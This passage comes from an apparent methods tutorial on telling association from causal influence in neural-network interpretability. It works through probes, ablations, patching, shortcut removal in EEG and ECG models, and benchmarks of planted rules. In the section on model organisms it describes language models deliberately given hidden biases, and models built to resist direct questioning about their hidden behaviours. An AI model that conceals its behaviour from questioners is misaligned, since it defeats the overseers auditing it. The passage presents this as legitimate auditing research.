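Of these methods, only input edits work on a model whose internals are secret. The best edits change the concept and as little else as possible. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov et al., 2026) describes training a radiology model with pairs of descriptions that read alike but differ clinically, so that the model has to attend to the finding instead of the wording. Such pairs would also suit a test, because a change in the output would be unlikely to come from style or length.

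For patching, a natural control is to take the replacement activation from another input with the same value of the concept. This control matters because, in Quirke's clock-time experiment, a patch from a prompt with the same operation moved the answer as much as a patch from a prompt with a different operation.

### Average effect, necessity, sufficiency and selectivity

"Inflammation drives the output" can describe several quantities, which may differ a great deal for the same model. Suppose researchers run the surgical network twice for each of 1,000 patients, once with inflamed readings and once with normal ones, and sort the patients by what it predicts:

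| Network predicts a complication | Patients with inflammation | Patients without |
|---|---|---|
| With either set of readings | 60 | 100 |
| Only with inflamed readings | 180 | 150 |
| With neither | 60 | 450 |
| Total | 300 | 700 |

On the original records, the network predicts a complication for 240 of the 300 inflamed patients (80%) and 100 of the other 700 (14%), a gap of 66 percentage points. With inflamed readings for everyone, it would predict 490 complications, and with normal readings for everyone, 160. The *average effect* is the difference between these rates:

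p(y = 1 | do(c = 1)) − p(y = 1 | do(c = 0)) = 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33

So only half of the association reflects an effect of the readings. The rest arises because inflamed patients differ from other patients in further ways that the network uses.

Among cases where the concept is present and the output is positive, the *probability of necessity* is the share in which removing the concept would make the output negative. Here it is 180 of 240, or 75%. Among cases where the concept is absent and the output is negative, the *probability of sufficiency* is the share in which adding the concept would make the output positive. Here it is 150 of 600, or 25%. When this network predicts a complication for an inflamed patient, the prediction usually depends on the inflammation, but inflammation alone is seldom enough to produce that prediction.

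Both definitions come from Pearl. They are counterfactual, but researchers who can rerun a model can estimate the probabilities directly by counting outcomes, once they have decided which edit represents the concept. Bjøru and colleagues base their concept explanations on the probability of sufficiency, which suits someone who wants to know what would change a decision. Someone asking why the network gave its output will often care more about necessity, and in the example the two probabilities differ by a factor of three.

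An average effect can also hide individual effects that cancel out. If readings that indicated inflammation made the network predict a complication in 150 patients and stopped it from predicting one in 150 others, the average effect would be zero even though the output changed for 300 patients. Researchers should therefore report how many outputs changed in each direction.

*Selectivity* compares an intervention's effect where it should matter with its effect elsewhere. (This is different from the probe selectivity described earlier.) Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, split inputs by whether a rule applies to them, and write δ₊ and δ₋ for the shares of outputs that an ablation reverses on each side. Then

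strength = max(δ₊, δ₋)

selectivity = δ₊ − δ₋

An ablation that reverses 60% of outputs where the rule applies and 10% elsewhere has a strength of 0.6 and a selectivity of 0.5. An ablation that reverses 90% where the rule applies and 85% elsewhere is stronger, but its selectivity is only 0.05, so it has probably damaged the model as a whole.

### A pattern that worked against the rule it predicted

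The clearest case in which association and intervention give opposite results comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, in which Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, two rules always gave the same answer. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nested rule also requires every closing bracket to come after the opening bracket it pairs with.

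All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. To find out which rule each had learned, Li and colleagues tested them on strings such as (()))(, which has three brackets of each kind but is not properly nested. Some models classified these strings as valid and others as invalid. A small group classified strings by the first bracket alone.

The researchers then looked at attention heads. In the example, the fifth bracket is a violation because closing brackets outnumber opening ones by that point. On familiar strings, some heads separated violations from other positions by attending more to one or the other. Models with such heads were much more likely to apply the nested rule to the unfamiliar strings. Single-layer models had no such heads and never learned the rule. This association suggests that the heads implement the rule, but does not establish it.

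Li and colleagues tested this by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which erases the pattern. *Violation-detecting heads* always attend more to violations. In models that had these heads on the unfamiliar strings, erasing the pattern made the nested rule less accurate. *Sign-matching heads* attend to violations only if the whole string has more closing than opening brackets, and otherwise attend to the legal positions. In models with these heads, erasing the pattern made the nested rule more accurate. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing attention with its average, also lowered accuracy in the first group of models and raised it in the second.

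Sign-matching heads were also far more common. Of the models with violation-tracking heads on familiar strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type. All the unfamiliar strings end with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a sign-matching head attends to their legal positions and away from the violation. This may be why the models did better without it. About a quarter of the heads labeled sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on the unfamiliar ones, so a head's label doesn't always apply to new inputs.

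In a further experiment, 79 language models turned English statements into questions. Models with an attention head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary ("does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait") were more likely to use sentence structure rather than word order on new sentences. Ablating these heads left the models' behaviour essentially unchanged.

Li and colleagues argue that such patterns are worth finding even if they cause nothing, because people can use them to predict how a model will treat unseen inputs. That is a good argument for reporting associations, but it doesn't justify claiming that the attention pattern produces the nested rule, and for the most common kind of head the opposite happened.

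### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe's direction can be a poor direction to push activations in. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first equals the concept plus 20 times some noise unrelated to the concept, and the second equals the noise alone. A probe can recover the concept perfectly by subtracting 20 times the second activation from the first, so its direction is (1, −20). But the *encoding direction*, along which the activations vary with the concept, is (1, 0), because changing the concept changes only the first activation.

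Suppose the rest of the model uses only the first activation. Pushing along the encoding direction until the probe's reading rises by 1 also raises that activation by 1. Pushing along the probe's own direction until the reading rises by the same amount raises the first activation by only 0.0025, because nearly all of the push goes into the noise. The two directions are almost at right angles (their cosine is 0.05).

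*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* reports corresponding cosines of 0.03 to 0.06. Its models received a sequence of labelled positions and predicted the next label. The labels usually followed a threshold but sometimes an interval, and the researchers measured how many observations passed before a model's predictions switched to the interval. As described earlier, pushes along the encoding directions changed when this switch happened, but pushes along the probes' directions did not.

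The evidence for the positive half of that result is weaker than the evidence for the negative half. The researchers had decided in advance to count a direction as effective if a push of 1 unit on the probe's reading moved the switch by at least one observation. No direction met this standard in any model, and the clear effects came from larger pushes. In models that had gone through further training without interval sequences, a push of 32 units cut the delay relative to an ideal predictor from 6.4 observations to 3.1 in one version and from 5.6 to 3.8 in another. A push of the same length in a random direction left the delay in the second version at 5.6, so the size of the push alone does not explain the effect.

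But the same push made models switch even when the threshold rule was correct. It was not very selective, and may have made the models more likely to switch in general instead of supplying evidence for an interval. If the researchers had tested only sequences that followed an interval, the push would have appeared to restore a lost concept.

### Features that serve only the probe

Another way to test a probe is to remove the parts of the model that produce its reading. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traces, for each prompt, which internal features contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the model's choice of next word. A prompt might quote an insult inside a harassment report, for example, so that the text contains toxic language but the likely next word is a neutral one like "removed". The researchers removed the features that served only the probe, those that served only the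 next word, or those that served both. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truthfulness score | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Next word only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Shared | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the probe-only features cut the score by more than half without changing a single top word.

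Toxicity may still influence what the model writes. The shared features contributed at least as much to the toxicity score, and removing them changed the next word in 38% of prompts. The outcome measure is also coarse, because a word can become much less probable and still rank first. And the result didn't hold for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features changed the top word in a quarter of prompts.

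The 100% in the third row is less informative than it looks. The researchers selected those features for their contribution to the top word, so we would expect removing them to change it. The comparison also has no random removals of the same size, which would have shown how easily the top word changes.

The smaller Llama-3.2-1B gave a similar result for toxicity. For truthfulness, removing the probe-only features changed no top words, but it hardly changed the truthfulness score either. As far as the probe could detect, the intervention left the concept almost unchanged, so the unchanged words are no evidence about whether truthfulness affects the output.

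### Removing a shortcut from a medical model

Association and intervention often agree. The most carefully controlled example involves the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity as voltages on the scalp relative to some reference. Analysts can later recompute the same recording with a different reference. The choice of reference has nothing to do with the patient's health, but if one hospital uses a particular reference and also treats the sickest patients, a model may learn to associate that reference with illness.

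Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) created this situation deliberately in *PhysioTRACE*. They took normal and abnormal recordings, each in three versions with different references, and converted them into activations using a neural network with fixed weights. They then trained two simple classifiers on those activations to detect abnormal recordings. One reference tended to accompany abnormal recordings in the *exposed* classifier's training data, while the reference was unrelated to the diagnosis in the *control* classifier's training data.

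A probe identified the reference from one network's activations with 93.3% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This shows that the reference can be decoded from the activations, but both classifiers receive the same activations, so the probe's accuracy can't show which classifier uses the reference.

To test for use, the researchers reweighted 185 unseen recordings so that the link between reference and diagnosis was the same as in training, absent, or reversed. The exposed classifier's AUROC fell from 0.828 to 0.722 to 0.599, while the control's stayed at 0.768. Their measure of reliance is

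G = (exposed, same link − exposed, reversed link) − (control, same link − control, reversed link)

which came to 0.228. Subtracting the control's change removes whatever the reweighting does to any classifier.

They then removed the reference from the activations, using two directions estimated from training recordings without looking at the diagnoses. This took out 2.1% of the variation in the activations after rescaling, and G fell from 0.228 to −0.002. Removing each of ten randomly chosen pairs of directions that accounted for the same share of the variation left G between 0.221 and 0.231. Removing the reference hardly changed the AUROC in ordinary use, which went from 0.768 to 0.770.

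For example, the exposed classifier gave one normal recording a 76% chance of being abnormal with one reference, but 14% and 19% with the other two. The control's estimates ranged from 32% to 36% across the three references. After the removal, the exposed classifier's estimates were 42%, 34% and 32%, so it classified all three versions as normal.

Ten random controls are few, but their results span only 0.010, while the real removal moved G by 0.230, so chance is very unlikely to explain the effect. The figures so far come from one network, but the result held across five networks for each of two training methods. Mussabayeva and colleagues built the shortcut themselves, which limits what the result shows about ordinary medical models. It also means that they knew the right answer and could confirm that the method found it.

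A later test used 8,888 heart recordings (ECGs) made on two devices. The device was naturally linked to whether a recording was normal, as 82% of the recordings from one device were normal, compared with 29% from the other.

| Model and data | G before removal | G after | Change in ordinary AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, trained on the task only | 0.197 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| EEG, also trained to reconstruct its input | 0.225 | 0.001 | +0.001 |
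| ECG, model ECGFounder | 0.023 | 0.002 | −0.004 |
| ECG, model CLEF-Small | 0.060 | 0.022 | −0.039 |

The device was easier to decode from ECGFounder than from CLEF-Small (AUROC 0.96 versus 0.90), but the classifier built on CLEF-Small relied on it more than twice as much. Ranking the models by how easily the device could be decoded would therefore have put them in the wrong order of risk.

### Neurons that arithmetic depends on

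Sovrano and colleagues combined rules with interventions by attaching a rule to each important neuron. They gave three language models sums such as "93 + 95 =" with numbers below 300. First, they learned rules that separated the problems a model got right from those it got wrong, and used these rules to choose test problems. They then replaced neurons with their average values, in groups at first and then singly, and kept each neuron whose replacement might plausibly reverse at least a fifth of the answers on one side of a rule. Finally, for each neuron they kept, they learned a rule that predicts which answers its replacement would reverse. Candidate conditions included "the first number is divisible by 3" and "the result is between 175 and 200".

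The table counts a neuron's rule as accurate if the rule's predictions on unseen problems correlated at 0.70 or higher with what happened. The last two columns give the share of answers that at least one of the neurons could reverse on its own.

| Model | Accuracy | Neurons found | With an accurate rule | Right answers broken | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 100% | 72.8% |
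| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 100% | 48.6% |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 100% | 11.7% |

For Qwen2-7B, most of the important neurons had a short rule that correctly predicted the result of an intervention on problems the researchers had not used to find the rule. This is much stronger evidence than a match between a rule and a familiar category.

The 100% figures reveal little about any one neuron, because with 135 neurons to try, each answer had 135 chances to change. GPT-J also got only 2% of the problems right, so there were very few correct answers to break. The corrected answers had just as many chances to change, so they don't show that Qwen2-7B contains 135 neurons that reduce its accuracy.

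Sovrano and colleagues claim only that these neurons are necessary under ablation, not that any of them is sufficient for a right answer or that the set is unique. They intervened only while the models were generating their answers, so the results don't cover neurons that matter while a model processes the problem.

The rules associate properties of a problem with the effect of ablating a neuron. They do not yet show that, for example, the size of the result drives the model's answer through that neuron. Researchers could test the condition itself by changing it while keeping the rest of the problem similar. If the rule for a neuron covers results between 175 and 200, then ablating the neuron should make the model get 93 + 95 (188) wrong, but not 93 + 115 (208). Even if this happened, the neuron might not carry information about size. Yavuz's capital-city neurons, for example, were essential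 to the answers but had nearly the same activations for every question.

The experiments also show that attribution scores are not a reliable substitute for interventions. Sovrano and colleagues used a gradient-based attribution score to shortlist neurons. Of the 50 highest-scoring neurons in Qwen2-7B, 37 were in layer 27 and none were in layer 3 or 4. But of the 50 neurons whose replacement had the largest measured effects, 42 were in layers 3 and 4.

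### When the edit itself produces the effect

An intervention can change the output even if the concept has no influence on it. The most common reason is that the edit creates a situation that never occurs in normal use. Edits to a model's internal activations can do this as easily as implausible patient records, and the problem is harder to spot. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 for half of all prompts and 10 for the other half. Replacing it with its average sets it to 5, a value it never normally takes, and the later layers' response may not reflect how the model normally works.

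Sovrano and colleagues checked for this in Qwen2-7B by replacing each neuron's activation with the observed value closest to its average. The number of neurons they could attach a rule to fell from 135 to 50. Both methods could still change every correct answer, so the overall finding held, but the list of important neurons depended heavily on the replacement value. Researchers should therefore try at least two replacements and put the most trust in components that matter under both. Patching in activations from a real run also helps, although an activation that is normal in one prompt can be abnormal in another.

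Many edits affect more than one concept. With CLEF-Small, removing the device direction cut G by 63%, more than any of 100 random removals. But the direction also carried information about the patients' hearts, so ordinary AUROC fell by 0.039, almost four times the loss Mussabayeva and colleagues had agreed to tolerate. They therefore did not recommend the removal. Without a limit set in advance, it would have been easy to report the 63% and describe the drop in AUROC as modest.

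It was also unclear whether the concept being measured was the device itself. In these data, the device is associated with the year of the recording and the kind of patient. A classifier given only age, sex and recording year, with no ECG, had a G of 0.061, about the same as CLEF-Small's. The model may therefore have been using signs of who the patient was, in which case "relies on the device" would be a misleading description of a correct measurement. The EEG experiment avoided this problem because each recording existed in all three versions.

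Researchers can check whether an edit affected other concepts by running fixed probes for neighbouring concepts before and after it. If removing "inflammation" from the surgical network also halves the accuracy of a probe for infection, the edit tests both concepts together. Changing the concept in more than one way also helps. Raising C-reactive protein and raising the white-cell count have different side effects, so if both edits raise the predicted risk and matched controls do not, the evidence that inflammation is responsible is stronger than from either edit alone.

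### What a null result means

When an intervention doesn't change a model's output, researchers need to check that the intervention worked before concluding that the concept doesn't matter. The truthfulness test on Llama-3.2-1B would fail this check because the probe's score barely changed.

Researchers also need to know how small an effect they could have detected. If an edit reverses none of 200 predictions, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. With 20 predictions, it could be 14%. Researchers should report this interval alongside the smallest effect that would have mattered. PhysioTRACE's procedure returns the verdict "no reliance" too easily. It does so if G is below a set minimum, but also if the interval for G includes zero, so a large estimate from a small, noisy sample could get the same verdict as a precise estimate near zero. In the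 one case where Mussabayeva and colleagues reached this verdict, G was 0.00007, well below the minimum of 0.01. "Not detected" would be a better verdict when the interval includes zero but G is not below the minimum.

Backup components are a harder problem. In the bracket models, erasing the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated across models, at 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the models contain spare circuits that take over on familiar inputs but fail on new ones. When an ablation has little or no effect, researchers should repeat it on inputs where the candidate rules disagree, because a backup that follows a different rule would produce a different output there.

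Researchers usually deal with backup components by ablating more components at once, but this can hide effects as well as reveal them. Sovrano and colleagues compared their group-by-group search with a test of each shortlisted neuron. In Qwen2-7B, the search found 120 of the 160 neurons whose replacement broke right answers, including all 48 of the strongest, but only 11 of the 168 whose replacement corrected wrong answers. Replacing a large group probably does so much damage that the model can't answer correctly, even if replacing just one neuron in the group would have corrected its answer.

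A positive control helps with all of these problems. Researchers can apply the same intervention to a concept they know affects the output and see whether the test detects that effect. If the surgical network's output clearly depends on age, but removing "age" from its activations changes nothing, then a null result for inflammation by the same method is not evidence that inflammation has no effect.

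Null results from input edits are usually more informative than null results from ablating a component. After an ablation, the rest of the network can still get the same information elsewhere, whereas an edited record gives every part of the network the new value. This advantage holds only if the edit covers every sign of the concept. If researchers set protein and temperature to normal and the predictions stay the same, the network may still be detecting inflammation from the white-cell count or from a prescription for an anti-inflammatory drug. The researchers have shown only that these two readings, changed together, do not drive its output for these patients.

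## Testing the method on models whose rule is known

When a test on the surgical network finds no effect of inflammation, the researchers have no known rule to check the result against. They can test the method on a network that they have trained to follow a rule they chose. If they train it to predict a complication only when C-reactive protein is high and the patient is in intensive care, then a method that reports that the network uses fever is wrong, even if fever seems a sensible predictor to a surgeon. Researchers call a model with a deliberately trained behaviour a *model organism*, and the rule it was trained to follow is a planted rule.

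### Planting a rule and checking that it took

Training can teach a model something other than the intended rule. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained language models to choose rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis when the patient is a woman. A model that chose it for everyone would pass a test on women alone, so they also tested each model on questions where the patient was not a woman. They kept only models that chose the diagnosis often for women and rarely for other patients.

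A method should also be tested on data in which nothing is planted, as in the exact-null tests described earlier. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tests methods for finding interactions, where one trait of an imaginary person changes how another trait affects a language model's answers. It rebuilds real answers so that each trait has its own effect but no two interact, which means any interaction a method finds is a false alarm.

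*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of this kind for if-then rules. In its car-purchase scenario, a model reads a one-sentence description of a car and answers yes or no to buying it. The description always gives the car's brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, condition, year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price. For each model, the researchers drew a random decision tree that tests between one and four of these ten fields. With a tree of depth 1, the rule might be to buy any car from 2010 or earlier, while a tree of depth 3 might combine colour, horsepower and drivetrain.

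They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples per rule, using about 1,000 wordings. They kept a model only if it followed its rule in more than 95% of 2,000 new cases, written in a format absent from its training data. To confirm which fields mattered, they changed one field at a time, holding the rest fixed, and counted a field as relevant if changing it altered the output more than 1% of the time. The answer key therefore lists the fields that affect the output, but not how the network computes it.

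Some models learned to follow their answer with the true reason, some to answer without a reason, and some to give a false reason taken from another tree that shared no fields with the real rule. There were 20 models for each combination of depth, type of explanation and scenario (the other scenarios involve choosing films and spotting policy violations), for a total of 720.

### What ten examples and a tool can recover

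Two language models act as the investigator in these tests. GPT-5.1 receives ten cars with the tested model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 other cars. Accuracy is the share of the tested model's answers that the rule reproduces, so it measures fidelity. A separate F1 score compares the fields named in the rule with the true ones.

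One tool simply asks: it starts the model's reply with its answer and the word "because", and lets the model continue. Two others score each field by gradients. The better of them, *relevance patching* (RelP), modifies how scores pass backwards through the network. The *logit lens* translates activations at intermediate layers into the words they would favour if they came from the last layer. The remaining tools list sparse-autoencoder features or trace a circuit through similar features. These are averages over all three scenarios, in per cent:

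| Information added to the ten examples | Accuracy, no explanation | Accuracy, true explanation | Accuracy, false explanation | Field F1, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's continuation after "because" | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
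| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

The results for car purchases alone look similar. Without explanations, accuracy was 80.6% with RelP, 74.2% with the logit lens and 74.4% with no tool.

RelP helped far more with naming fields than with predicting answers, because predicting answers also requires the right cut-offs and the right combination of fields. With trees of depth 4, about 81% of the fields that the RelP investigator named were correct, but it found only 46% of the fields in the true rule, and its rules gave the right answer in about 61% of new cases. An investigator can therefore identify fields that influence the output without knowing the rule.

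These gains look smaller next to another baseline. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that generates random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and predicts by a vote of the rest. It has no access to the model's internals, but it does use the fact that the rule is a tree over these fields. It scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones, where RelP scored 78.7%. GPT-5.1 had evidently not used all the information in the examples.

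### When the model would have told you anyway

On models with true explanations, RelP raised accuracy by 6.4 points, but letting the model finish its sentence raised it by 8.8 points. The RelP gain therefore doesn't show that looking inside the model revealed its rule. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the *elicitation confounder*: a tool may seem to expose something hidden when the model would have stated the rule if asked.

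Asking the models with false explanations worked slightly worse than using the examples alone, and the resulting rules mentioned fields from the false explanation 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

Plunkett and colleagues found that models could partly report planted preferences without any training in reporting them. Leaving explanations out of the training is therefore not enough, and researchers have to measure how much direct questioning reveals. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, goes further and requires its models to resist direct questioning, because a model that reveals its behaviour when asked is trivial to catch.

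The same confounder appears in the medical models that Wang and colleagues built. Besides the bias about women, they planted biases toward aggressive treatment for young patients and low doses for Asian patients. An investigator who could only question the models found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. When the models gave biased answers, their written reasoning used the patient's race 79% of the time, gender 44% and age 9%. Across 163 models, the correlation between a model openly using its bias and the investigator finding it was 0.79.

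Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can improve an ideal investigator's predictions of a model's answer. This investigator already makes the best possible use of the examples, the model's explanation and the new case, so a tool can help only if its output contains further information about the answer. The less further information it contains, the smaller the maximum possible improvement.

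The limit is loose: by their formula, about 0.03 bits of extra information would allow a gain of up to 10 percentage points, and a fair coin toss carries 1 bit. The limit also applies only to the ideal investigator. A real one can benefit from a tool that adds no information but draws attention to a pattern in the examples, and the tree-voting program suggests this may have happened here. A gain over a weak baseline therefore does not prove that the tool read anything from inside the model.

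### Which field it is, and whether it matters

To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores that each gave to the five two-valued fields in 80 car-purchase models. They first calculated how much of the variation in the scores depended on which field was being scored, then how much more depended on the field's value (such as new or used), and finally how much more depended on whether the field was in the model's rule. Each figure is an R², the share of the variation explained:

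| Tool | Which field it is | Added by its value | Added by being in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |
| Plain gradient | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features, favouring rare ones | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

These scores show the difference between association and causal influence. The logit lens picks up domain concepts. Its average score for "condition" was −4.0 in models whose rule ignored condition and −3.3 in models whose rule used it. For "brand", the averages were −9.9 and −9.5. A car's condition thus scored much higher when it had no influence on the decision than its brand did when the decision depended on it. With RelP, the average was higher in models whose rule used the concept, rising from 2.5 to 9.0 for condition and from 3.0 to 10.2 for brand.

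Someone studying a single model would see only that "condition" scored well, and a car dealer would expect condition to matter. The researchers could detect the mistake because they had many models with different rules over the same fields. They chose each rule's fields at random, so a field's identity was nearly unrelated to whether it mattered, and they could separate the two.

They also tested, one field at a time, whether the scores could be used to distinguish fields in the rule from the others. Over all ten fields, RelP had an average AUROC of 0.90 and the plain gradient 0.85, while the logit lens had 0.50, the same as guessing. For colour, the logit lens had an AUROC of 0.22, so its readings tended to be higher when colour was not in the rule.

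The test suits gradients because its answer key, like a gradient, depends on how the output responds to changes in the input. A method that works on input fields may still fail on components inside a network. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a gradient-based shortcut for estimating the effects of patching components gave estimates opposite to the measured effects once training had converged.

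Other tests with known answers have not found a single best method either. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares attribution methods on tables of artificial data and finds that none is best in every setting. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, studied language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers. When either of two cues is enough for a confident answer, removing one might lower the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, although the log-odds fall from 4.5 to 2.8. Accordingly, when probabilities were extreme, SHAP scores calculated from log-odds recovered planted "or" rules more reliably than scores calculated from probabilities, but they did worse on "and" rules. A researcher who doesn't know which kind of rule the model follows can't choose between the two calculations on this evidence, and would do well to run both.

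### How far the result depends on the planting

Pando's models are small, every relevant field appears by name in the input, and the rules are short. Zhong and colleagues accept these limits but argue that they make the failures more worrying, because tools that struggle in an easy setting are unlikely to work in a harder one. Their argument depends on planted rules being at least as easy to read as natural ones, and there is some evidence that they are not.

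Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 of the car-purchase models that gave no explanations. The original training had lowered the quality of their ordinary conversation to about 86% of the base model's. Most of this damage disappeared when the researchers taught the same rules by a gentler method, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. The logit lens's recovery of the rules tended to improve most in the models whose general abilities improved most. Four measures of the models' condition accounted for 25% of the variation in how the logit lens's results changed, beyond what tree depth explained. This is only a correlation, but damage to the models may explain some of the logit lens's poor results.

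Wang and colleagues also found that a tree's depth overstates how complicated its rule is. Half of the 20 depth-2 rules, and 2 of the 20 depth-3 rules, gave the same answers as a rule that uses only one field. In one depth-3 tree, every test except "is the car used?" led to the same answer on both branches. For depth-4 trees, the best single-field rule gave the right answer in 70.5% of cases on average, higher than the RelP investigator's 61% across Pando's scenarios. This comparison favors the single-field rules, because Wang and colleagues chose each one after seeing all 100 answers.

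These differences in complexity also produced a misleading correlation: more capable models had rules that were easier to recover. This held even for the investigator who saw only ten examples and never interacted with the model, so the model's general ability could not have helped. Simple rules were easier to guess, and training on them also did less damage to the model's general ability. The correlation vanished once the researchers accounted for how well a single field could reproduce each rule.

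Individual scores are unstable too. Five runs of the RelP investigator on the same depth-3 model produced five different rules, with accuracies from 0.47 to 0.87. Averages over hundreds of models can still be reliable despite this variation, but a single run on one planted rule provides very little evidence about the method.

The way researchers plant a behaviour in a model can affect a test's result as much as the choice of tool. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 models, each with one of three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the seven training methods they used so that models with the same habit displayed it about equally often. The success of four interpretability tools still varied greatly with the training method, and few patterns held across habits and tools. The habits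 were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into a model's normal training, and much harder when a model had learned them by imitating another model's answers. A tool's score on one set of models with planted habits is therefore weak evidence of how well it finds rules that a model learned by itself.

### Concepts that the input does not name

Pando's sentences give the price as a number, but the surgical records have no entry for inflammation, so a method has to connect it with whatever signs are there. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) provides a test closer to that problem, using free text such as forum posts about symptoms and personal statements from job applicants.

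They wrote down a causal model of the concepts, including, for example, how gender affects education and how education affects an applicant's quality, and had GPT-4o write texts from the resulting values. To create a counterfactual, they changed one concept, recalculated everything that depends on it, and generated the text again with the same author and outline. The difference between a model's outputs for the two texts is the reference effect that an explanation has to match, so they measure each concept's influence on the model instead of building it in.

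They scored explanations by how often they correctly ordered the effects of two concept changes, where guessing would be right about half the time. The best method, which averaged 0.74, finds an existing text that resembles the original but has the changed concept, and compares the model's outputs for the two. Asking a language model to rewrite the text scored 0.49. Erasing a concept's linearly decodable information from the activations scored 0.46, although they could test this only on the symptom posts and on open models. Comparing similar existing texts therefore worked better than the two methods that tried to intervene. As with the probes described earlier, a direction from which a concept can be decoded may be a poor place to intervene.

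This supports Pando's distinction between containing a concept and using it, but not its conclusion in favor of gradients, because Toker and colleagues tested no comparable gradient score. The two benchmarks also hold different things fixed. When LIBERTy changes an applicant's gender, the applicant's education may change too, so a model that uses only education can still show an effect of gender. In Pando, a field that affects the output only through another field would count as irrelevant.

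In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched language models' ordinary responses for odd behaviour instead of planting it, then edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model misstated the range in 1 of 30.

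Karvonen and colleagues then asked another language model to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. Access to sparse-autoencoder features, or to either of two tools that describe activations in words, made its predictions no better than reading the conversation did. This matches Pando's result for tools that read activations, but the same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradient scores.

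The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the concept and the behaviour. But when Karvonen and colleagues checked one tool's descriptions, they found an explicit statement that the concept caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. The predictor had to guess at causes from what appeared together. The researchers had barred it from editing the prompt and rerunning the model, since that would have given it the answer.

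## Wording a finding and judging someone else's

Readers of interpretability papers often have to guess at causes, much as the model in Karvonen and colleagues' study had to predict the effects of edits. The authors' choice of verb strongly influences what readers conclude.

### Sentences that fit the evidence

The table below uses the hypothetical results given earlier for the surgical network. In the last two rows, researchers set the C-reactive protein and temperature values to normal for 300 patients with inflammation.

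| Result | A justified sentence | A sentence that overreaches |
|---|---|---|
| Association only | "Of the patients the rule selected, 90% had a diagnosis of inflammation, compared with 30% of the others." | "The network predicts complications by recognising inflammation." |
| Association on one axis | "Of the five conditions we tested, only inflammation was clearly decodable from the activations (81% accuracy, against 49–52% for the others)." | "The network represents clinical concepts." |
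| An intervention effect without a matched control | "Normalising two signs of inflammation reversed 90 of 300 predictions. We did not test whether equally large changes to other readings would do the same." | "Inflammation drives the network's predictions." |
| An effect with controls on one dataset | "At this hospital, normalising two signs of inflammation reversed 90 of 300 predictions, while matched changes to unrelated readings reversed 15." | "The network relies on inflammation to predict complications in surgical patients." |

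The last overreaching sentence extends the result to hospitals nobody tested, and from two readings to inflammation itself, though it may well be true. The justified sentences are longer because each includes a comparison, but an author who needs a short title could still write "A rule that selects surgical patients with inflammation".

Adding "may" to an overstated claim doesn't fix it. "Inflammation may drive the predictions" still describes an effect that nobody has measured, though it is fine as a hypothesis if the next sentence labels it as one. When Joshi and colleagues graded claims in published papers, they treated "may encode" the same as "encodes". Hedges were also rare. Of the 99 claims they judged stronger than the method allowed, only 3 had a note recording an explicit hedge.

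Overstated claims were equally common in abstracts and elsewhere, at 53% in both, even though abstracts leave little room for qualifications. They were more common in papers on circuit discovery, averaging 64% per paper, than in applied work, at 35%. Applied researchers tend to describe how well a system performs, so they have less use for verbs such as "computes" and "stores". "Stores" is especially tempting when editing some weights changes the model's answer about a fact. Those weights influence the answer, but the fact need not be located there.

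### Two cancer papers

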